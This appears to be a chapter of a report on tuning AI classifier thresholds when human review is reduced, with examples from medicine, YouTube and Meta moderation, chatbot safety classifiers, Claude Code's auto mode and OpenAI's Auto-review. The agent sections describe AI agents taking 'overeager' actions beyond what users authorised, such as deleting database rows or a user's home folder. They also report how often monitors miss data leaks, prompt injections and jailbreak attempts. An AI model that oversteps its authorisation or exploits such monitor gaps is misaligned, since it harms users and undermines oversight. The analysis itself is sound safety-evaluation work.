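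*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the more useful figure is that about one wrong answer in ten led to harm. This is still far less than in the mammogram experiment, and it suggests that specialists don't necessarily stop thinking when they work with a tool that is usually right. The 0.2% figure is low mostly because the tool is good. It would rise if the same pathologists used a worse one, even if they stayed just as careful.

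*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens when a model withholds its prediction. The researchers gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. An AI model scored each cause. The researchers then looked at decisions where the model's score was wrong, along with a small share of correct scores that they included on purpose.

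| Decisions where the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | AI score shown | AI score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

In the last column, the screen displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Clinicians had already confirmed that this message expressed no opinion about the patient. The message removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses. These clinicians found 69% of the needed treatments when they worked unaided, but only 58% when a tool was present and gave no answer. A team that measures u in the cost formula by taking the tool away will get 69%, which is too high for the workflow it actually runs. Clinicians always saw the unaided cases first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. In an exploratory analysis,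 misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 among those who had.

Whether reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own may also affect how many errors they catch. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, reports that wrong answers with fluent explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians, too, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

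It remains unclear whether reviewers do better when they see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points. The AI was also right most of the time, so deferring to it would raise a physician's score. Alone, it averaged 87%, slightly more than physicians scored with it in either order, as Meyer and Kuchar's model would predict when one partner is much stronger. Medical Economics reports that an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* similarly concludes, from medicine and other fields, that where AI alone consistently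 outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest recent measurement of human review comes from software development. Claude Code is a program in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its older mode asks the developer to approve each command that isn't already permitted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company decided to replace most of these approval requests with a classifier that blocks risky actions, and describes an experiment comparing the two.

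Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the disagreements, and the other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

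| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. About 17% of testers who met a dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

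The testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Of the 116 commands it allowed, they stopped 6, or about 5%. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Using both checks together would have stopped 89.6% of all the commands, barely more than the classifier alone. Six is a small count, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% would not be a strong backstop.

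Anthropic's figures from ordinary use show that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work. The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something done differently. But the contrast shows that the same people do read and object when asked about the direction of their work.

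There are good reasons to be cautious about generalising from this experiment. Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show whether a few people would catch nearly everything while the rest catch nothing. The decline over a session comes from comparing different testers, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each would see the command. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-positive rate for either side.

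Developers were evidently not eager reviewers even when protecting their own machines, which partly answers the objection about other people's code. By Anthropic's count, 62% of real users had at some point turned off the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are among the riskiest.

### A nominal backstop or a badly designed one

These results could mean that reviewers caught little to begin with, so removing them does little additional harm. In the earlier example, where the reviewer read every case and found 80% of unflagged harm, removing the reviewer raised misses from about 150 to about 680 per 1,000 harmful cases. If the reviewer finds only 13.6%, the system already misses about 600 with the reviewer in place, and removal adds fewer than 80. The organisation made its mistake long before it removed anyone, when it chose a threshold that assumed a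 more effective reviewer than it had.

The other reading is that the interface made poor use of capable people. A developer who answers dozens of near-identical prompts in the middle of other work is doing a different job from one who considers a single plan. But fatigue is only part of the problem. Even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so cutting the number of prompts would not be enough on its own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes that where the volume is high, people stop approving single actions and instead define in advance a set of reversible actions that the system may take alone, then audit a sample. Ghanem predicts that this would catch more errors than approving every action, but offers it as a hypothesis and describes the result that would refute it.

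The two readings imply different results, so an organisation can test them before deciding whether to remove its reviewers. It can show the same planted command to similar people under a redesigned review, for example as part of a short summary of consequential actions. If the catch rate rises sharply, the people were capable and removing them would lose a useful check. If it stays near 14%, the case for keeping them in that role is weak. Anthropic's experiment tested only one interface, so it can't show which reading is right. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

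### Measuring h, f and u

The most direct way to measure what reviewers catch is to plant cases with known correct answers in their ordinary work. Each of the three probabilities needs a different kind of planted case.

| Planted case | What the tool shows | Share to count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A flag | Reviewer confirms the flag | h |
| Harmless | A flag | Reviewer confirms the flag | f |
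| Harmful | No flag | Reviewer finds the harm anyway | u |

For harmful cases the tool didn't flag, the team can use past incidents that came to light later. To check how far a checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks, Ghanem divides the share of errors that get past both by the share expected if their misses were independent. A result of 1 means independence, and a higher one means that they tend to fail together. For Anthropic's testers and classifier, independence predicts that about 100 commands would get past both. The actual number was 110, a ratio of 1.1. This ratio looks harmless because the testers missed most commands anyway, so u is worth reporting beside it.

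When harm is rare, it is hard to get a large enough sample. To estimate a u of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs roughly 250 planted misses, and more if it wants separate figures for new and experienced reviewers or for the start and end of a shift. Planting that many cases quickly can distort the result. If one flag in 20 is normally true and the plants raise this to one in five, reviewers have more reason to take flags seriously, and h will look better than it is. The team can spread the plants thinly over months. It can also make planting permanent, as Ghanem recommends for keeping reviewers alert, but then the measured rates are valid only while the planting continues.

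Planted cases show how often reviewers are right, but not how the tool affected their judgement. To measure that effect, the medical review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* gives an example from radiography, where participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

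Reviewers who record a judgement before seeing the flag may also defer to it less, so rates measured this way apply to a workflow in which reviewers always judge first. If reviewers normally see the flag straight away, the team should ask for a prior judgement on only a random part of the queue and measure h, f and u from planted cases in the rest.

Ghanem suggests a cruder check that needs no planted cases. It compares how often reviewers override the tool with how often the tool is wrong. In the first example, about 85% of the cargo screener's flags are false, so a reviewer who overrides only 1% of the flags must be confirming nearly 99% of the false ones.

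## Content and misuse classifiers: flagging for review or blocking outright

Online platforms use classifiers to score posts, videos and messages by how likely they are to break the rules. A platform can respond to a high score by sending the post to a moderator, removing it at once or suspending the author's account. Wrongly suspending an account does far more harm than wrongly sending a post to a moderator, so each action needs its own threshold.

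An invented example shows how far apart the thresholds can be. Suppose the score is an accurate probability that a post breaks the rules. Leaving a violating post up causes 10 units of harm, and so does removing a harmless one. A review counts as 1 unit, and the moderator catches 90% of violations and never removes a harmless post. Suspending the author prevents another 5 units of harm if the post is a violation, but causes another 500 if it isn't.

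| Choice | Worth it when the probability of a violation exceeds |
|---|---|
| Send to a moderator instead of doing nothing | 11% |
| Remove at once instead of sending to a moderator | 82% |
| Suspend the author as well as removing the post | 99% |
| Remove instead of doing nothing, with no moderator available | 50% |

Without a moderator, neither of the first two thresholds is right for removal. At 11%, the platform would remove many harmless posts, and at 82% it would leave up many that it should remove. The system in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) likewise sends moderators only the comments that score between two thresholds. The employer decides what share of comments the moderators have time to check, perhaps 20% a day, and the developers tune both thresholds to fit. Fully automatic moderation uses a single threshold. A site's rejection threshold can therefore depend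 on its staffing, so a staff cut is a reason to retune it even if the comments and the classifier stay the same.

The right threshold also depends on which posts the classifier scores. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) separates user-reported posts, which are quite likely to be harmful, from the much larger stream of new posts. One threshold determines which reported posts the system removes without a moderator, and another determines which new posts it lets through without inspection.

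Suspension raises a further problem because the classifier scores posts one at a time, while a suspension depends on the flags an author accumulates. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and the platform suspends anyone with three flags in a year. Someone who writes 300 harmless posts a year would collect three false flags on average, and if the errors were independent, about 58% of such people would lose their accounts. Real errors cluster, so the risk would be higher for people whose dialect or subject matter often triggers false flags, and lower for others.

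### YouTube in 2020

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software mostly flagged suspect videos for people to review. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter. In March 2020, the company sent many of its reviewers home and let its software remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. Limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

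YouTube set different thresholds for different policies and actions. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. It also stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually cost a creator their channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence in the violation. The stricter threshold for strikes made each wrongful removal less harmful to the creator.

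The table compares the quarters before and after the change with a quarter two years later. The 2020 appeal figures come from The Verge Today, and the 2022 figures from Google (2022). The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
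| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 | 29,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | about 3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% | 11% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Reports differ on YouTube's first-quarter removals. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, while Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million. Only the lower figure fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

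Appeals and removals both doubled, so creators contested about the same share of removals as before, but they won about twice as often. That is good evidence that accuracy fell, as YouTube had expected, although some of the reinstatements came from appeals in earlier quarters. Reinstatements show that at least 1.4% of removals were wrong. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about half of all removals would have been wrong. The true share was probably well below half, because creators are probably more likely to appeal when they think they are in the right, but the data can't narrow it much further.

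They also don't show whether YouTube changed its thresholds. The company wrote of casting "a wider net", which could mean lower thresholds. But reviewers had been clearing "millions" of flagged videos a quarter, so removing every flagged video at the old threshold might by itself have produced much of the increase of between 5 and 6 million removals. Total removals are only a rough guide because they also vary with what people upload and with the rules. YouTube removed about 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, when reviewers were still at work.

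Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software was the first to detect 95% of the removed videos. That figure doesn't measure how many videos were removed without human review, because a person may have decided to remove a video after software detected it.

By September 2020, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, acknowledged that machines couldn't be as precise as people, Tubefilter reported. YouTube now describes a system with two thresholds, in which software may act alone when its confidence is high but in most cases flags the video for a trained reviewer before any action is taken. The share of appeals that succeeded fell to 11% by 2022, as one would expect after restoring review, but the classifiers, the rules and the people who appealed could also have changed in those two years.

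### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction. It estimated that 10–20% of the millions of removals it made each day in December 2024 may have been mistakes. In January 2025, it announced that it would focus its automated searches on illegal and severe content and wait for user reports before acting on lesser violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also switched off automated systems that made too many errors, gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds for automatic removal and, in some cases, required several layers of review.

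Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. Because Meta made all these changes together, the published figures don't show how much the higher thresholds contributed. The number of mistakes also falls when a company removes less content, and Meta acted on less content in many policy areas.

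Precision avoids that problem because it is a share of removals, not a count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives global precision as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. About one removal in eleven or twelve is therefore still wrong, only slightly better than the favourable end of the December 2024 estimate. The 75% reduction covers only the United States, so comparing it with global precision is loose, but the comparison suggests that much of the fall in mistakes may have come from removing less, and a smaller part from removing more accurately.

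Raising a threshold should also let more violations through. Meta estimates how many get through from prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating material. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in early 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Prevalence in most other categories barely changed. Prevalence of violent and graphic content had reached 0.19–0.20% by the third quarter of 2025, but Meta said that new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples explained much of the rise, so the later figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

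Machines may soon produce those labels too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta is using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove content and label the samples, the prevalence figure will omit any type of violation that both miss. A sample that people label independently would guard against this.

Meta is now replacing human reviewers with AI. *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) sets out a plan to rely less on outside review companies as newer AI systems prove consistently better than the company's existing methods. In one early test, a system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that large language models were handling about half of review requests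 by June 2026, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

In Meta's later tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Changing a threshold normally can't do both, so the systems evidently separate violations from harmless posts better than the reviewers did, which is an argument for replacing them. But an average can improve while results for some languages or subjects get worse. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Separate error rates for each language and policy would help settle the disagreement and show where a single threshold does the most damage.

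### A score for other people's websites

A company that scores content for other websites doesn't know how many moderators each site has. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for qualities such as toxicity. A toxicity score of 0.9 means that about nine in ten readers would consider the comment toxic, which is different from a 90% chance that it breaks a particular site's rules.

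The Perspective guidance that ModsysML reproduces bases thresholds on how many moderators a site has. A site with few moderators might publish every comment that scores below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A publisher with a large team might review every comment but spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain.

The guidance offers no threshold for automatic rejection. It describes Perspective as "not intended for fully automated moderation", because models will always make mistakes and people need a way to correct them. Conversation AI, the research project behind the tool, also advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. The guidance says that comments containing words such as "gay" or "muslim" sometimes got higher toxicity scores because those words appeared so often in abusive training comments. A moderator can recognise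 a harmless comment about someone's own identity, but an automatic threshold would reject it.

Websites could ignore this advice with a single setting. The Coral Project, which made commenting software for publishers, connected its product to Perspective. In one description, it explains that the software warns the commenter and, if the revised comment still scores as toxic, holds it for a moderator's decision. In its installation instructions for the plugin, it states that the software rejects comments above a threshold, which is 0.8 by default. Without a moderator, the threshold that would have set the length of the review queue instead determines which comments are published.

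Jigsaw has announced that its *Perspective API* will close on December 31, 2026. Sites that move to another tool can't safely reuse their old threshold, because a cutoff of 0.8 may give a different sensitivity and false-positive rate with a different model.

### Chatbots

A chatbot answers in seconds, and no company could have a person read every reply before sending it. Classifiers that guard chatbots have therefore worked without human review from the start. A second, stronger classifier can still act as a kind of reviewer.

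Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen for attempts to get dangerous help from its Claude models, especially with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the "constitution". Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the first version on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24%.

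Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for a newer version. To test detection, Anthropic had people attack the system about 198,000 times over some 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked across many dangerous questions. This test was harder than the earlier one, but it doesn't give a comparable detection rate because nobody knows how many of those attempts a weaker system would have stopped.

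Nearly all of these refusals may still be wrong, because dangerous requests are so rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, at most one refusal in 50 is correct. Refusing may still be reasonable, since a wrongly refused user loses an answer and can often ask differently, while a missed request could help someone build a weapon. The same precision would be too low to justify closing an account on every flag.

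The newer version cuts false refusals partly by checking in two stages. The first classifier checks every exchange but adds little compute, because it uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its reply. It flags suspicious exchanges for a stronger classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. Suppose the first classifier flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those. Together they refuse 0.05% of harmless exchanges (5% × 1%), and the second check, which takes more compute, runs on only about a twentieth of the traffic.

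As in the cargo example, the second check misses some of what the first one catches. If the first stage catches 99% and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 94%. Designers should therefore set the first threshold to flag very readily, as they would for a tool whose flags go to a human reviewer. In the cost formula, the second classifier's computing cost replaces the cost of a human review.

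The same mistake is possible when the second check is another classifier instead of a person. If a company dropped the second classifier to save money and kept the first one's threshold, it would refuse 5% of harmless exchanges, a hundred times as many as before. The company must also measure the second classifier's 1% false positive rate on exchanges that the first one flagged, because both are likely to misjudge the same exchanges, such as a toxicologist's legitimate questions.

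### Checking the user in advance

If nobody can review each reply, a company can review who gets access instead. In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

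When people vet applicants instead of reviewing each request, there are two reasons to raise the threshold for refusal. Approved organisations should send fewer malicious requests, so the base rate is lower. They also lose more from a wrongful refusal, because a security team may need help that a classifier would block for an unvetted user. If vetting cuts the share of dangerous requests from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 and the harm from each kind of error stays the same, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a refusal rises about tenfold.

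A reviewer who vets an organisation once can't judge the requests it makes six months later. Someone may steal an approved account, or an employee may misuse it, and the looser threshold for approved users will apply to them too. Unlike a moderator's mistake about one post, a mistaken approval affects every later request. Vetting can also shut out legitimate independent researchers. It works best alongside some monitoring of approved users, especially for sudden changes in their requests.

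### Appeals

An appeal may never reach a person. Meta promised in March 2026 that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users could often appeal only to more AI. A second model can correct some mistakes, but if it resembles the first, it is likely to misread the same posts. A low rate of successful appeals could then mean either that the first decisions were good or that both models make the same mistakes.

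Delay in reversing a block also matters, because restoring an account doesn't recover the lost time. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action, Wallace reports. In Brazil, where the president's campaign had accused Meta of restricting its posts, the company told the electoral court that a person would review, within two hours, any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. A platform can offer that to a handful of accounts, but it would need a large staff to offer it to everyone.

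Even quick and careful appeals do little to catch harmful material that the classifier misses. Raising the removal threshold therefore tends to reduce appeals and reinstatements, as happened at Meta in early 2025, whether or not more harmful material gets through. A team that judged its threshold by appeals alone would see an improvement each time it raised the threshold, and its results would look best if it removed nothing.

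Reports from other users reveal only the misses that somebody notices and recognises as harmful. Random samples give a better estimate of how many there are. YouTube uses them to estimate its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, which was 0.10–0.11% in the quarter of 2022 when creators filed 271,000 appeals. A chatbot company can similarly have people or an independent system examine a sample of the exchanges that its classifiers allowed. Such a sample may contain no dangerous requests, so the company also needs to plant some.

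## Checks on AI agents: from comments and approval prompts to automatic blocking

AI agents that write software edit files, run commands and send data to other machines, and some of these actions are irreversible. Companies check agents at two points. A code reviewer reads a finished change before it joins the main codebase, and a permission checker decides whether each command may run. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to advise people, whereas the newest permission checkers replace the person who used to click "approve".

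### A code reviewer tuned for people

OpenAI trained the reviewer as part of its coding agent, Codex. It can search the whole codebase and run code before commenting on likely bugs, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, judge a possible comment by its expected net benefit:

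P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

C_saved is the damage avoided if the comment is right, C_verification is the cost of the developer's time to check it, and C_false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong. A comment is worth showing when the total is above zero, or in other words when

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) ÷ (C_saved + C_false alarm).

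OpenAI accepted lower recall in its code reviewer in exchange for higher precision, because developers bypass tools that raise too many false alarms. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. These rates don't account for bugs the reviewer didn't mention. OpenAI did test recall, but on issues people had already identified, so a bug everyone had overlooked couldn't count as a miss.

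OpenAI also uses automated checks during training to grade the code its models write. Those checks can be over-sensitive because a false alarm during training doesn't waste a developer's time. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas the human-facing reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both jobs risks failure in both.

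Now suppose a team merges every change that receives no comments. Under the reviewer's settings, a lack of comments means only that no suspicion was strong enough to justify a developer's time. To use invented numbers, say a bug does 20 units of harm if it reaches the main codebase, and developers who read the code find half of such bugs unaided, so a correct comment saves 10 units on average. If the team loses 2 units checking each comment and another 3 when it is a false alarm, a comment is worth showing when it is more than 38% likely to be right.

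Once nobody reads the code, a correct warning prevents the full loss of 20 units. Suppose another agent investigates each warning, which counts as a loss of 2 units, and a false alarm adds only 1 more. A warning is then worth raising when the probability of a bug is above 14%. At the old threshold, code that the reviewer considers 30% likely to contain a bug would merge without comment, for an expected loss of 6 units. The threshold therefore has to fall, as it did in the earlier example of a reviewer who read every case. A merge gate needs high recall, like the training-time checks, but it lacks their extra information, and its false alarms delay real work.

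A lower threshold wouldn't help with bugs that the reviewer doesn't suspect. The same model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so it is likely to miss some of its own bugs. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less computing time, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

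### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission checker that the company introduced in March 2026 and made the default on most individual and team plans that August. Tools that only read or search skip the checker, as do commands that match narrow rules set by the user. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip it, because developers can review them in the version history. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

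The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a one-word answer. If it flags the action, a reasoning stage examines the same material more carefully and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification from the agent can't affect the outcome.

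Anthropic measured false blocks on ordinary commands from its own staff. It measured misses on synthetic attempts to leak data and on real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
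| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage replaces the human reviewer in the cost formula. It clears about 95% of the safe actions that the filter flags and wrongly clears about 11% of the dangerous ones, so f is about 5% and h about 89%. It also adds information. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, d′ rises from about 2.9 for the filter alone to about 3.6 for the two stages together. As with the two-stage classifiers for chatbots, the filter's lenient setting makes sense only because a second stage checks the actions it flags.

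The 17% miss rate is 9 of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this set, which probably makes the filter's 6.6% too favourable. No whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.

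In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It says that auto mode is an improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully.

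In a later test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, whereas the 52 overeager actions in the earlier test came from an agent that was trying to help. Anthropic had also seen some of the attacks in Apollo's test set while making its changes.

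The results on attacks Anthropic had never seen are more informative. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false blocks, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions overall.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment with 1,053 testers but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm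 across all sessions in either mode.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's checker handles far fewer actions. Codex normally runs in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and its access to the network. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside those limits, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

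| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests, and Auto-review reduced that to 3. The sandbox accounts for most of the reduction from 10,000 to 720.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false-positive rate was 0.9%, but people often approve dangerous commands, so some of the denials were probably correct. The approval rate also doesn't measure how often Auto-review approved dangerous requests, because a checker that approved everything would score 100%.

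OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure misses. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers three types of attack. It fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added others, including destructive deletions and data tampering, mainly because Auto-review let through actions that it rated as not serious enough to deny. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with those ratings. Recall therefore depends partly on which actions the test's makers consider serious enough to block.

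Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate and auto mode's 17% don't show that Auto-review is better at catching overeager actions. OpenAI wrote its cases to be dangerous, while Anthropic collected its cases from real work, where the danger may be less obvious. Anthropic's sample is also small, and the 9–30% range it allows for auto mode's miss rate includes 9.7%.

Codex users can avoid approvals altogether by choosing full access, which removes the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, he said the deletions happened most often with full access on and Auto-review off, when the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests drive users to full access. If automatic blocks annoy users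 as much, a false block can do more harm than the interruption, because a user who turns the checks off loses their protection against every later mistake.

### False blocks in a long session

Even with a low false-positive rate per action, the chance of a false block during a session can be high. If each safe action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n safe actions is 1 − 0.996ⁿ.

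| Checked actions | Expected false blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

With the fast filter alone, a session would reach the same 98% after 45 checked actions. The number of checks matters as well as the error rate. At the proportions in OpenAI's example, 1,000 actions would lead to 72 reviews. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, more than twice auto mode's, the chance of at least one false denial across those reviews would be about 48%.

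Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier with these error rates would also block something in about 10% of sessions if each had 26 checked actions and none were dangerous. Most blocks may well be false. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier makes about five false blocks for every correct one.

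False alarms also add up within a single action when a checker applies many rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) used synthetic actions to test models that score each proposed action against 23 rules and interrupt the agent if any score reaches 0.5. Beno's company, Agent Approve, is developing a product of this kind. With one-sentence rules, the model Jev 1.14 raised false alarms in 2.49% of individual rule checks but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. If the false alarms had been independent, it would have interrupted about 44%. The actual share was lower, probably because several rules tended to raise false alarms on the same action.

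Errors also cluster within a session, because an agent working on one task for hours tends to issue similar commands. For a given average rate of false blocks, clustering makes a session more likely to finish with none, but also more likely to have several in a row.

### Retrying, stopping and asking

After a block, auto mode sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. Anthropic says a false block therefore usually leads to a single retry. If each block ended the session instead, the classifier would need a much stricter threshold.

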